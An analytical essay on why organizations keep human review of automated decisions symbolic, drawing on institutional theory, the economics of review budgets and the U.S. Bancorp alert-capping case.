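# Why institutions keep human review of automated decisions symbolic

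## What human review is for, and when it is only symbolic

Human review is a step in which a person must approve, change or reject an automated system's proposed decision before it takes effect. This arrangement is commonly called "human in the loop". Lenders, hospitals, recruiters and welfare agencies all use it, and governments rely on it heavily. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance papers and manuals from around the world that call for a person to oversee the algorithms public bodies use.

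For example, a customer might ask his insurer to pay for repairs to his roof. Software reads the form, the policy and the photographs, compares them with past claims and proposes a refusal, with a one-line reason saying that the damage came from wear, which the policy excludes. An employee sees the proposal on her screen and can confirm it, change it (to pay half, say) or reject it and pay in full. The office sends a letter in her name only after she has clicked. It requires her signature on every refusal, but claims that the software proposes to pay go straight through.

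An employee who reviews automated decisions may spend twenty minutes on a file and telephone the customer, or she may click "confirm" two hundred times a day. Both count as human review. Many institutions create this step but leave the employee able to do little except click. Explaining why means looking at the institution more than the employee, but it also requires some idea of what her review is for.

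### Four jobs for a reviewer

Institutions often don't specify what human review is for. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that policymakers who add a person to an automated process rarely say what that person should do, so nobody can judge whether the person helps. They list nine possible roles and note that one person often fills several at once. Human review of decisions about individuals has four main purposes.

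The simplest purpose of human review is to catch errors. The software may have misread a date or matched the claim to a policy that the customer cancelled, so its answer is wrong by its own rules. Crootof and her co-authors treat correcting bias as a closely related purpose. An output may be accurate on the data that trained the system and still reflect a pattern that society rejects, as when software refuses more claims from a poor district because earlier staff did. Because the claims office shows its employee only proposed refusals, she can catch a wrong refusal but not a wrong payment.

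Using discretion in unusual cases is harder, because the software has applied its rule correctly and the result is still wrong for the customer. For example, a customer may file after six weeks when the rule allows four, because he spent those weeks in intensive care. Crootof and colleagues describe software that estimates the risk of an operation and may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion, which is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one. Green connects the demand for discretion to courts, police departments, schools and welfare agencies, whose staff must treat everyone alike while also responding to each person's circumstances, and no formula can set the balance between the two. A reviewer who makes exceptions too freely undermines the consistency for which the institution bought the software, while a supervisor who counts every departure from the rule as a mistake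 will count sound exceptions as mistakes too.

Hearing the person affected can matter even when the outcome stays the same, because a customer wants to tell his side, get reasons and argue with them. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of this idea. On the strong version, the mere presence of a human decision-maker shows a respect that a machine cannot show. On the weak version, the person matters because she gives reasons, takes account of circumstances and leaves room for a challenge. An employee who clicks without reading would still show the customer a little respect on the strong version, but none on the weak one. The weak version is more convincing, since it is hard to see what respect a customer receives from someone who never opened his file.

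Someone must also answer for the result. If the customer complains or sues, the insurer can point to a person who decided. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer may fairly carry this responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A reviewer who lacks these becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for an outcome she could not affect.

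Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar conclusion from philosophy and psychology. They hold that oversight exists to reduce risk, and that a person who reliably does so must meet four conditions: causal power (she can make a real difference to the system or its effects), epistemic access (she knows enough about the risk and how to avert it), self-control (she can choose a course and follow it through) and fitting intentions (she wants to avert the risk). The first three, they argue, are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. If they are right, an institution cannot fairly hold a reviewer accountable for missed errors after denying her the means to catch them, though it might still manage to do so in court or in the press.

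Some of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list are less respectable than others. A person may be there to slow a process down, which can be sensible, or to preserve a job. A person may also play a "stand-in" role, in which their presence shows that somebody has done something about automation, whether or not the work behind it happens. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there for this reason, but they give no count.

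### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time, information, competence, authority and protection from reprisal to do any of the four jobs properly. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) give nearly the same list in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* and propose that organizations test for these conditions instead of just declaring that a human is in the loop.

Time is the easiest to put into numbers. If the claims office sends one employee 200 proposed refusals in a seven-hour working day, she has about two minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes fifteen minutes, she can read 28 of them and can only glance at the other 172 or skip them. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, points out that the time needed varies with the task. A person can quickly check that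 a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. Similarly, two minutes may be plenty for a duplicate claim and far too little for a disputed claim about a roof.

Information means the evidence itself, here the photographs and the policy, and not just the software's one-line reason. It also means knowing how far to trust the proposal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks that the reviewer have the system's confidence, the factors behind its output and its known limits in front of her when she decides, so a manual in a shared folder would not be enough.

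To be competent, the employee must know enough about roofs to tell storm damage from wear, and enough about the software to know where it tends to go wrong. Both the EDPS and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommend training on cases that the system got wrong, which helps with the second requirement.

Authority is the right to depart from the proposal and have that decision take effect. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on large language models, defines override authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. But a formal right can have no effect in practice. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. In the claims office, the equivalent would be a "reject" button that sends the claim back through the same software with the same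 data.

Reviewers need protection from reprisal to use their authority to override decisions. If the office ranks staff by files closed, each override takes the employee twenty minutes and lowers their ranking. The EDPS notes that operators may also hold back from overriding a system for fear that its recommendation will later prove correct. *LAAF* adds that no design of the review step can guarantee the institution's own willingness to accept the consequences of an override.

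These five requirements are things an institution can supply or withhold, whereas the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues describe the state of the reviewer. The lists mostly correspond, but none of the five requirements matches the condition of good intentions. A reviewer with all five may still not care, or may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. An institution cannot supply good intentions directly, but it can undermine them. The EDPS observes that time limits, cost limits and profit targets all shape what operators try to do. The five requirements are therefore necessary for real review but do not guarantee it.

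Human review is symbolic when it exists on paper but nobody could reasonably expect it to change outcomes, because the reviewer lacks time, information, competence, authority or protection. Lacking just one of these can be enough. For example, review is symbolic if an expert has an afternoon for each claim but no power to pay it, or if a clerk has full powers but only ten seconds. These shortages also vary in degree, so the same reviewers can give simple claims real review and difficult ones only symbolic review.

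Other writers distinguish symbolic from meaningful review slightly differently. Kasneci and Kasneci's "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgment, is very close to the definition here. *LAAF* focuses on conduct, contrasting ceremonial sign-off with review in which a person actively questions the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning. The EDPS focuses on results, calling oversight meaningful when it improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. A well-equipped, hard-working reviewer who makes decisions worse would fail the EDPS's test. Under the definition here, she is a bad reviewer but not a symbolic one, and the remedy is not more time or authority. The definition also leaves out motive, since an office may make review symbolic on purpose or by letting the workload gradually grow.

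### Why the records look the same

If a court asks the insurer to show that a person reviewed the roof claim, the insurer can produce a log entry with a name, a date, a time and the words "refusal confirmed". The entry would look the same whether the employee studied the photographs for twenty minutes or clicked while reading the next file. It shows almost nothing about whether the employee had the time, knowledge and freedom to disagree, except perhaps through the gap between one timestamp and the next. Kasneci and Kasneci conclude that a recorded review may be weak evidence that the organization could have detected or stopped a harmful decision, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about an institution's declaration that oversight exists.

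The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers override, that is, reject or change. An institution can easily calculate it from its logs, and a very low rate looks like proof of rubber-stamping.

A low override rate does not by itself show that human review is symbolic. Three claims offices could each review 1,000 proposed refusals and override 10, a rate of 1 percent, with very different results. In the first, the software made 10 mistakes and the staff reversed exactly those. In the second, it made 100 mistakes and the staff caught 10, so 90 customers went without money that the insurer owed them. In the third, it also made 100 mistakes, but the staff reversed 10 sound refusals and let all 100 bad ones stand. In general, *r* = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *r* is the override rate, *e* the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong ones that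 reviewers override, and *f* the share of correct ones that they override. The log supplies only *r*. Kasneci and Kasneci make the same point, noting that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, either the model is good or the review is ceremonial, and an outsider cannot tell which from the approval rate.

A high correction rate is no more conclusive than a low one. Reviewers who overturn a third of all refusals may be correcting poor software's mistakes or adding errors of their own, so *Just AI Governance* recommends reading correction rates together with a qualitative review of cases. The calculation is even less reliable for discretionary decisions. Two sensible people may disagree about whether the man in intensive care should have his money, and then there is no agreed value for "wrong" to put into the formula.

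The override rate becomes informative once *e* is known from another source. If an independent audit finds that one refusal in ten is mistaken, a 1 percent override rate means that reviewers miss at least nine in ten mistakes. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting known errors among the cases and measuring how many the reviewers find, along with the average time they spend on each case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the software. Planted errors, if they resemble the real ones, would distinguish the three offices, because staff who reverse every mistake would find all of them, staff who reverse one mistake in ten would find about a tenth, and staff who reverse only sound refusals would find none. An audit of agreements would find no mistakes in the office with the good software, but it could hardly separate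 the other two, where 90 and 100 of the 990 agreements are wrong. Both checks cost money and may produce a finding that the institution would rather not have on file, so whether anyone runs them depends on who would gain from the result.

### Whose incentives matter

An insurer, its claims manager and its software vendor have different interests in human review. The insurer wants decisions that are cheap and that outsiders accept, and each override costs it staff time as well as the claim payment. The claims manager answers for this quarter's backlog, but probably not for a lawsuit in three years. The vendor sold the system on the savings it promises, but has reason to describe it as advice, because the buyer's employee tends to be held responsible if she makes the final decision. Green argues that policies requiring human oversight let vendors and agencies shift accountability for an algorithm's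 harms to the operators at the bottom.

The reviewer wants to keep her job and protect her record, and she may prefer a symbolic role to none. Crootof and colleagues note that professional groups defend a human place in automated work partly to preserve those jobs. The regulator needs something it can inspect. Crootof and colleagues also remark that a person in the loop is a tempting target for rules because she is easy to identify. Counting signatures is much easier than testing whether the people who signed could have refused. The customer has the most at stake in the single decision and sees the least of how the office made it. He cannot tell from the letter whether anyone read his claim. His failure to appeal proves little, since people may not know the procedure or may fear that complaining will count against them. *Just AI Governance* raises this difficulty about using the number of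 objections as a measure.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the worst arrangement as one that gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do it, and so creates an illusion of control. Most of the parties above can live with that illusion, and some of them profit from it. Researchers and critics have offered seven main explanations of why it persists, and more than one may hold in the same office:

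- Institutions keep review as a ceremony for regulators, courts and customers who expect to see a person in charge, while daily practice goes its own way, a lasting gap that sociologists call decoupling.
- Real review takes paid hours, and an institution that bought software to save those hours has little wish to buy them back.
- Managers measure and reward reviewers in ways that make agreeing with the system the safe and quick choice.
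- A nominal reviewer is legally useful, because her signature may take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions or satisfy a rule that demands meaningful human involvement, a standard that different laws word differently.
- When the system fails, the reviewer takes the blame that would otherwise reach the institution or the vendor.
- The promise that a human decides makes the system acceptable to people who would resist a decision by machine alone.
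- Thin review is often the right amount, on the contrary view, because closer review would cost more than it saves or would replace good recommendations with worse human ones.

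## Review as a ceremony for outside audiences

Sociologists were studying procedures that exist mainly for show long before software began to propose decisions. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed that organizations adopt many structures because society regards them as proper, and then keep those structures apart from the daily work. Their proposal offered an explanation for why field researchers kept finding rules that staff broke and inspections too vague to control anything, which was hard to square with the common assumption that organizations create departments and procedures to coordinate their work. If Meyer and Rowan are right, schools, hospitals and companies were creating posts like that of a reviewer who cannot change anything long before decisions were automated.

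### How a review desk becomes a ceremony

Meyer and Rowan call a practice a myth when people accept it as the rational way to reach some goal without asking whether it works in the case at hand. Their belief may be true. An organization that adopts such a practice gains legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept that it acts properly, and legitimacy brings it customers, loans and some protection when things go wrong. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is the economic analysis that accompanies a business plan. Possibly nobody reads or believes it, but it reassures investors, and if the plan fails the managers can show that they acted prudently.

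In the claims office, the myth is that a decision about a person is sound when a person makes it. The laws and guidance that Green surveyed rest on this belief, and much of the public seems to share it. An insurer with no reviewer therefore looks careless, even if its software makes fewer mistakes than its staff used to. So it sets up a review desk, whether or not anyone has shown that the desk catches errors.

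A review desk kept for ceremony interferes with the insurer's work. To a manager with a monthly target, it is only an expense. A general rule also fits particular cases badly, so the insurer requires the same signature for a duplicate claim, which needs no thought, as for a disputed roof claim, which needs an expert. Outsiders make conflicting demands as well. Regulators ask for human judgment but want similar customers treated alike, and customers who want a person to read their file also want a quick answer.

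Meyer and Rowan consider four ways to resolve the conflict between required review and efficiency, and find a fault in each. The insurer could refuse to have a reviewer and argue that it is more efficient without one, but it would struggle to prove that its decisions are good and would lose the standing that a reviewer brings. It could apply the rule rigidly and ignore complaints about the delay, but its customers and staff would eventually lose patience. It could admit that the review is a formality, but that would defeat the purpose of having it. Or it could promise proper review next year, but it would then be admitting that this year's review is inadequate.

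Meyer and Rowan argue that institutions instead decouple, keeping both the structure and the old way of working but loosening the connection between them. Managers hand the activity to professionals and stop supervising them closely. They set goals too vague for anyone to miss and avoid data on results. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore their cure rates. The claims office can do the same by describing the reviewer's job as "ensuring appropriate oversight" and reporting how many files she reviewed, but never how many wrong refusals she stopped. Crootof and her co-authors treat the failure to say what a reviewer is for as a flaw in policy. On Meyer and Rowan's account, the vagueness is useful because nobody can show that a reviewer failed at an unstated task.

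Decoupling lasts only while nobody looks closely, so it depends on what Meyer and Rowan call a logic of confidence and good faith. The manager assumes that the reviewer reads the files. The reviewer assumes that the engineers tested the software, and the engineers assume that a reviewer will catch whatever they missed. Inspecting any of this would imply doubt and might turn up something embarrassing, so institutions inspect rarely or make the inspection itself a ritual. Meyer and Rowan observe that outsiders, including accrediting bodies, boards and government agencies, also take credentials at face value because doing so is more stable and more certain than checking. Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen's *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* argues that policymakers often promote such rituals knowingly, without expecting organizations to take them seriously.

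Review can be ceremonial without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan stress that people often act in good faith, and that staff who believe in the structure work informally to make things turn out well. A reviewer may quietly call a colleague about a claim that troubles her, although no procedure provides for it. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall.

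Meyer and Rowan's theory implies that institutions should rely most on ceremony where outsiders cannot easily judge results. They contrast a car, which buyers can inspect and a government can condemn, with a high school graduate, whom nobody can discredit in the same way. A bank whose software blocks good payment cards hears from angry customers within the hour, so it has a reason to give its reviewers real power. An employer whose software rejects a good applicant will probably never find out. Review of hiring software should therefore be more symbolic than review of blocked cards, even where the law asks for the same thing in both.

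### Two gaps behind the same signature

Later researchers mostly read decoupling as a gap between policy and practice, in which an organization doesn't follow its own rule. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this reading hides another gap, between means and ends, which they consider more common and more consequential. In means-ends decoupling, the organization follows its rule, but this does little or nothing to serve the purpose. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, give the examples of recycling schemes and staff diversity programmes, which a company may really run even though their contribution to its main goals remains doubtful.

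Suppose the insurer requires a reviewer to open the photographs and the policy before she confirms a refusal. On a busy afternoon she selects forty refusals and confirms them together without opening any of the files. Her name is on all forty, but the office has broken its own rule. This is policy-practice decoupling, and an investigator who could see which files she opened could prove it.

Now suppose she opens all forty, reads them, ticks a box for each document and signs. The office has fully followed its rule. But the customers took the photographs from the ground, where wear and storm damage look alike, and she has no authority to send a surveyor. All forty refusals go out, just as they would have without her review. This is means-ends decoupling, and checking whether she follows the procedure will not reveal it.

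The wording of the rule partly decides which kind of decoupling an office has. If the rule requires only that a person approve each refusal, a reviewer who confirms forty at once complies with it, and her office has moved from policy-practice decoupling to means-ends decoupling without any change in what she does. An institution can therefore easily close a gap between policy and practice by writing a policy that describes the practice. Means-ends decoupling also includes cases where review is not symbolic, such as when a well-equipped reviewer's overrides make decisions worse.

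Stricter enforcement may close the gap between rules and practice while widening the gap between practice and goals. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, a paper on voluntary sustainability standards, argues that standard-setters can secure compliance at the expense of the goal in fields where outsiders have trouble seeing what people do, what causes what, and what results follow. Human review has all three problems. Nobody can see whether the reviewer is thinking or knows whether her reading changed the outcome, and people may disagree about which refusals were wrong. If a regulator demanded at least three minutes on every file, reviewers would spend three minutes on each one, including the duplicates, and would probably have less time for the roofs.

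According to Bromley and Powell, organizations that try to monitor work of this sort end up with more complicated internal structures, constant reform, and resources diverted from the core task. In the claims office, this might mean an oversight committee, a new training module every spring, and reviewers who fill in forms about their reviews in the time they once spent on claims.

### Checking that produces comfort

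*The Audit Society*, a 1997 book by the accounting scholar Michael Power, tries to explain why auditing in Britain spread from company accounts into hospitals, universities and local government from the 1980s. Auditors can rarely check the work itself, since they cannot treat the patients or teach the students again, so they check whether the organization has a system for checking its own work. To pass, the organization must produce records that auditors can read, and its staff begin to arrange their work around those records. In Power's account, audits mainly provide comfort. Outsiders feel reassured because somebody checked, and they seldom ask what the check could have found. When a scandal shows that an audit missed something, people usually call for more auditing.

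A log of human approvals suits auditors because it is complete, dated and easy to sample. An auditor who draws fifty refusals and finds fifty signatures can report full compliance. The regulator relies on that report and the insurer's directors rely on the regulator's silence, so all of them depend on reviews that may have consisted of a four-second click. Courts can rely on such records too, since the legal sociologist Lauren Edelman found that judges often accept formal procedures as evidence of compliance.

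Bromley and colleagues quote Power's book on a practical sign of decoupling, which is that an organization creates special units, such as audit committees and audit officers, to deal with the external audit. The audit happens but has little connection to the organization's main work. An "AI oversight office" that answers the regulator's letters but never sits with the reviewers would fit this description. Power argued that in other cases staff absorb the audit's values until their work changes, sometimes for the worse. His book interprets documents and cases and does not measure how often either outcome occurs.

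### A test on share buybacks

Ceremony is hard to measure because, when done well, it leaves tidy records. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examines share buybacks, for which public figures show both what companies promised and what they did. A company's board may announce a plan to buy back a set number of its own shares. Investors tend to welcome such plans, partly because the cash then goes to shareholders instead of the managers' favourite projects. But the plan sets no date, and the company can buy only a few shares or none.

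Westphal and Zajac followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991, when investors were pressing managers to show that they served shareholders. The companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. Over the five years after a plan began, companies bought an average of 9 percent a year of the shares they could still buy under it.

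They then asked which companies kept their promises to buy back stock. They measured the chief executive's power over the board with an index of four facts: how long he had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after him, whether he also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors held. They also recorded whether a company shared directors with others that had not carried out their plans. Their statistical model allowed for possible differences between companies with buyback plans and the rest, and for cash flow, debt, size, industry and several other factors.

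Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their buyback plans, as did companies that shared a director with firms that had not carried out theirs. The link through shared directors held even when the other firm's empty promise concerned a long-term incentive plan for its executives and not a buyback, which suggests that managers learn to make empty promises in general. Both kinds of director link were stronger where the chief executive was powerful.

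The effects are modest. Based on the published coefficients, companies whose chief executive is one standard deviation more powerful than average repurchase about 0.4 percentage points less of the plan each year, compared with the average of 9. Westphal and Zajac used one-tailed significance tests, which are easier to pass. The study is better evidence that decoupling follows a pattern than that power explains most of it.

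However, companies can benefit from empty promises. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, a study of more than 400 corporations over ten years, Westphal and Zajac (1998) found that investors could react favourably to purely symbolic plans, and that such plans deterred more substantive reforms. If human review works similarly, an insurer with a powerless reviewer would keep its regulator quiet and might also avoid stricter rules.

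These results apply to a review desk only by inference, and the part about power applies best. Meyer and Rowan write as though the whole organization decouples to survive. Westphal and Zajac found that decoupling also serves particular people who would lose if the organization kept its promise. In the claims office, that person is probably the claims manager, since each override uses her staff's time. If so, review should be more thorough where the desk answers to someone else than where she runs it. Testing this would require access to the office, because there is no public count of the promises a review desk fails to keep, as there is for buyback plans.

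### When the software is the ceremony

Some courts have decoupled in the opposite direction. Many American courts give judges a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another offence. In her 2017 article *Algorithms in Practice*, the sociologist Angèle Christin used fieldwork to compare criminal courts with web newsrooms. She found a gap between what the algorithms were supposed to do and what staff did with them, which she called decoupling. Both legal professionals and journalists kept the tools at a distance by dragging their feet, gaming the numbers or criticizing them openly.

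Dasha Pruss reported a more extreme case in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). She interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, where the state's sentencing commission had recently introduced a risk instrument. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it useless or a waste of time. Pruss attributes this to local customs around presentence reports, changes the commission had made to the instrument after years of opposition, and poor communication with the judges, rather than to a general distrust of machines.

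Formally, software advises and a person decides in both the court and the claims office. In practice, the claims office treats the person's role as a formality, while the Pennsylvania court treated the software that way. Meyer and Rowan's theory can fit both cases because society holds two relevant myths at once: that people should decide about people, and that a modern institution decides by data. An institution under both pressures can adopt both structures and let staff settle in their daily work which one determines decisions.

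Control over that work seems to explain the difference. A judge has legal authority, a secure post and a professional tradition of deciding for herself, and nobody ranks her by files closed. The claims handler has none of these protections. The comparison also weakens the idea that automation bias alone explains rubber-stamping, since judges presumably have the same psychology as everyone else but did not defer.

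Pruss's account calls for caution because it relies on what judges told her, and a judge who says she ignores a score may still give it some weight. Her explanation also fits Meyer and Rowan's theory only in part. They describe organizations that shield their routines from an unwelcome structure, but judges have no need to shield theirs from a score that hardly reaches them.

### When a ceremony becomes real

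Meyer and Rowan present decoupling as a stable solution, but two studies from 2010 traced how it broke down. Sociologists call this change recoupling, meaning that practice comes to match a rule the organization had kept for show.

In *From Ritual to Reality*, András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had adopted a formal, formula-based budgeting system, but its officials went on allocating money by their own judgment. To keep up appearances, it had to recruit people with the technical training to run the system. The recruits believed in the system, and as they grew in number and influence, the agency began to use it in earnest.

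For *The Myth Incarnate*, Tim Hallett spent two years in an American urban elementary school that had long professed "accountability" while its teachers ran their classrooms much as they liked. When a new principal enforced accountability in the classroom, the teachers called the result "turmoil" because they had lost routines and a freedom they valued.

These cases suggest two ways a review desk might begin to do real review. An institution might staff it with people whose training makes them care about catching errors, and then promote them. Or the institution might get a new head who stands to gain by enforcing the rule. Westphal and Zajac's results point the same way, because companies carried out more of their plans where the board had more power over the chief executive. Tilcsik's recruits had expertise that the agency needed, so the first route looks unlikely at a desk staffed by poorly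 paid clerks who leave within a year. Recoupling can also increase reliance on the software. A court that hired analysts who believed in risk scores might, some years later, have judges who followed the scores.

Both studies describe a single organization where the change took place, so they show how recoupling can happen but not how often it does.

### Could the theory be wrong?

A theory that can explain an ignored reviewer, an ignored risk score and a ceremonial review that becomes real may seem able to explain any outcome. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, raise a similar complaint about the related claim that organizations under the same pressures grow alike. They write that after three decades of studies, researchers still need to make that claim falsifiable, because they haven't settled what kind of similarity would confirm it.

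Outside pressure alone does not fully predict how a firm will respond. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) conducted 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where outsiders knew much less than the firm, managers deliberately chose a response that suited their interests. Where outsiders disagreed about what they wanted, the response emerged without a plan.

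Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, see a basic contradiction in Meyer and Rowan's theory, which holds that people take institutionalized structures for granted as effective and necessary. People act on what they take for granted, so if staff ignore a structure and keep it for presentation, they evidently doubt it, and it was never fully institutionalized. Tolbert and Zucker add that a simpler theory may be enough, since organizations comply with outsiders who control resources they need.

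Their first objection loses much of its force at a review desk, because customers and legislators may assume that a person in the loop makes a decision safer even though the clerk who clicks two hundred times a day knows better. Their second objection is harder to answer. An insurer that fears losing its licence will appoint a reviewer whether or not anyone believes she makes decisions safer, so a theory of myths adds something only if it explains why regulators ask for a reviewer in the first place.

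The theory makes testable predictions, at least when it is applied only to human review. If review is a ceremony for outsiders, companies should rarely appoint powerless approvers where no outsider is watching, such as when software decides how many boxes of screws to order. If they appoint them there just as often, the audience cannot be the reason. Review should also be less symbolic where mistakes become visible quickly, as when a bank wrongly blocks a customer's card. If blocked cards get the same empty approvals as rejected job applicants, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

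The most useful sign of whether a company keeps human review for show is its willingness to measure whether reviewers catch errors. A company that cut back review only to save money should welcome a cheap test, because it could then close a review desk that catches nothing or defend one that works. If the desk is there for show, the company should avoid the test even if someone else offered to pay for it. Kasneci and Kasneci propose one such test, planting a few known errors among the files. Without it, an outsider who sees a reviewer with two minutes for each file cannot tell whether the review is for show or the budget is tight.

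## Review starved to save money

A tight budget can make review symbolic even when nobody is trying to impress an outsider. An insurer may want its reviewers to catch errors and still give them too little time, because it pays for their time while its customers bear most of the harm from errors.

### The cost that automation leaves behind

Before automation, an insurer's claims office might have paid an employee for half an hour's work on every claim. Once the insurer has bought software to process claims, each additional claim costs almost nothing unless a person has to review it. The reviewer's time is then the main expense that still grows with the number of claims, so it is the obvious target for further savings. If the number of claims doubles, the software can probably handle them, but the office must either hire more reviewers or halve the time they spend on each file.

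A claims manager sees reviewers' wages in her accounts every month, but no account records the wrong refusals that reviewers prevent. If she halves the review time, she sees the saving at once. The customers who lose money as a result are scattered, and few of them know that a longer review would have got their claims paid. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality.

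The insurer may even profit from errors that its reviewers miss. When it wrongly refuses a $2,000 claim and the customer does not appeal, it keeps the $2,000.

### What careful review is worth, and to whom

The following example uses invented numbers. Software proposes 100,000 decisions a month, 5 percent of them are wrong, and each wrong decision costs the person affected $2,000. Without review, errors would cost people $10 million a month. Reviewers cost the institution $60 an hour, and it can give them six minutes or six seconds for each decision.

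| | Careful review | Token review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 6 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Monthly cost of reviewers | $600,000 | $10,000 |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 5% |
| Errors caught | 3,000 | 250 |
| Harm prevented | $6 million | $500,000 |

Careful review takes 10,000 hours a month, or about 70 people, while token review takes little more than one person. Careful review costs $590,000 more and prevents $5.5 million more harm, so each additional error caught costs about $215 and prevents $2,000 of harm. An institution that had to pay for all the harm would choose careful review.

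But an institution usually pays for only part of the harm, through refunds, lost customers, lawsuits and fines. If it pays for 5 percent, careful review saves it an extra $275,000 but costs it an extra $590,000. Careful review saves it money overall only if it pays for more than about 11 percent of the harm ($590,000 / $5.5 million).

Token review costs $10,000 and prevents $500,000 of harm, so it saves money for any institution that bears more than 2 percent of the harm. Between 2 and 11 percent, an institution that cares only about money will choose token review even with no regulator watching. Below 2 percent, it would rather have no reviewer and will keep one only if the law or its public requires it. Cost can therefore explain thin review more easily than it can explain a review desk that catches nothing.

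Careful review saves an institution money if the institution's share of the harm exceeds (*c*₁ − *c*₂) / (*e*(*h*₁ − *h*₂)*L*). Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs per decision of careful and token review, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the shares of errors that each catches, *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, and *L* is the harm from each wrong decision. If better software cuts the error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, the threshold rises from 11 to 54 percent. The institution has much less reason to review carefully, although each remaining error hurts its victim as much as before.

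The result also depends heavily on how many more errors reviewers catch with the extra time. If six minutes let them catch only 15 percent of errors instead of 60, careful review would pay for itself only at an institution that bore at least 59 percent of the harm. The example leaves out sound decisions that reviewers would wrongly overturn, and counting them would make careful review even less attractive.

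### How U.S. Bancorp fitted its alerts to its staff

Outsiders rarely see how a company sets its review budget, but a criminal case made one public. The case was against U.S. Bancorp, the owner of U.S. Bank, which was then the fifth largest bank in the United States. American banks must look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department. Software screens the transactions and produces alerts, and investigators decide which alerts to report. The U.S. Department of Justice described what went wrong in a statement of facts that accompanied a 2018 agreement to defer prosecution, and U.S. Bancorp accepted the statement as true.

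U.S. Bank began using a commercial monitoring system called SearchSpace in 2004. One part of it scored transactions every month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set this part to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of one for every transaction above a given risk level. Managers lowered the number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. Another part of the system applied 22 rules, and managers capped alerts from the six that usually produced the most. For several rules about wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to investigate. The wire report for June 2013 flagged more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

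For much of this period, the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. It paid them less than the market rate, and competitors hired them away. By 2005 the bank's records described the caps as "increasingly based on staffing levels". In December 2009, the head of the anti-money-laundering programme wrote to the chief compliance officer that he expected the bank to file 47 percent more reports that year than in 2007, with only 15.6 percent more staff. He described his staff as "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting. He received no answer and asked again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

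The bank had a good way to find out what the caps made it miss. From at least 2007, investigators sampled alerts that had fallen just below the cut-off and examined them as if they had been above it. This below-threshold testing directly estimates the value of reviewing more alerts. The more sampled alerts deserve a report, the more suspicious activity the bank is failing to find and report because of the cut-off.

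According to the 2009 memo, 17 of 47 sampled items had led to a report. That is 36 percent, although the memo gave the figure as 26 percent. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests told the programme's head that the rate over the past year had averaged between 30 and 80 percent for the four queries they tested. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, wrote in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018) that the tests regularly showed the bank should have reported more than 25 percent, and as much as 80 percent, of the sampled transactions.

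Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank had nobody to investigate the additional alerts. In April 2012, it stopped the tests instead. The reason recorded in the committee's minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who supplied this argument acknowledged that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed it. According to the statement of facts, the main reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the resources to address. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see them.

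U.S. Bank was trying to save money and still avoided a cheap test of its review, so avoiding such a test does not prove that a company keeps review for show. Acting on the results would have meant hiring investigators, and ignoring them left written evidence that managers knew what they were missing. A company that has decided not to pay for adequate review has a reason to stop measuring, even if it did not set out to make the review symbolic.

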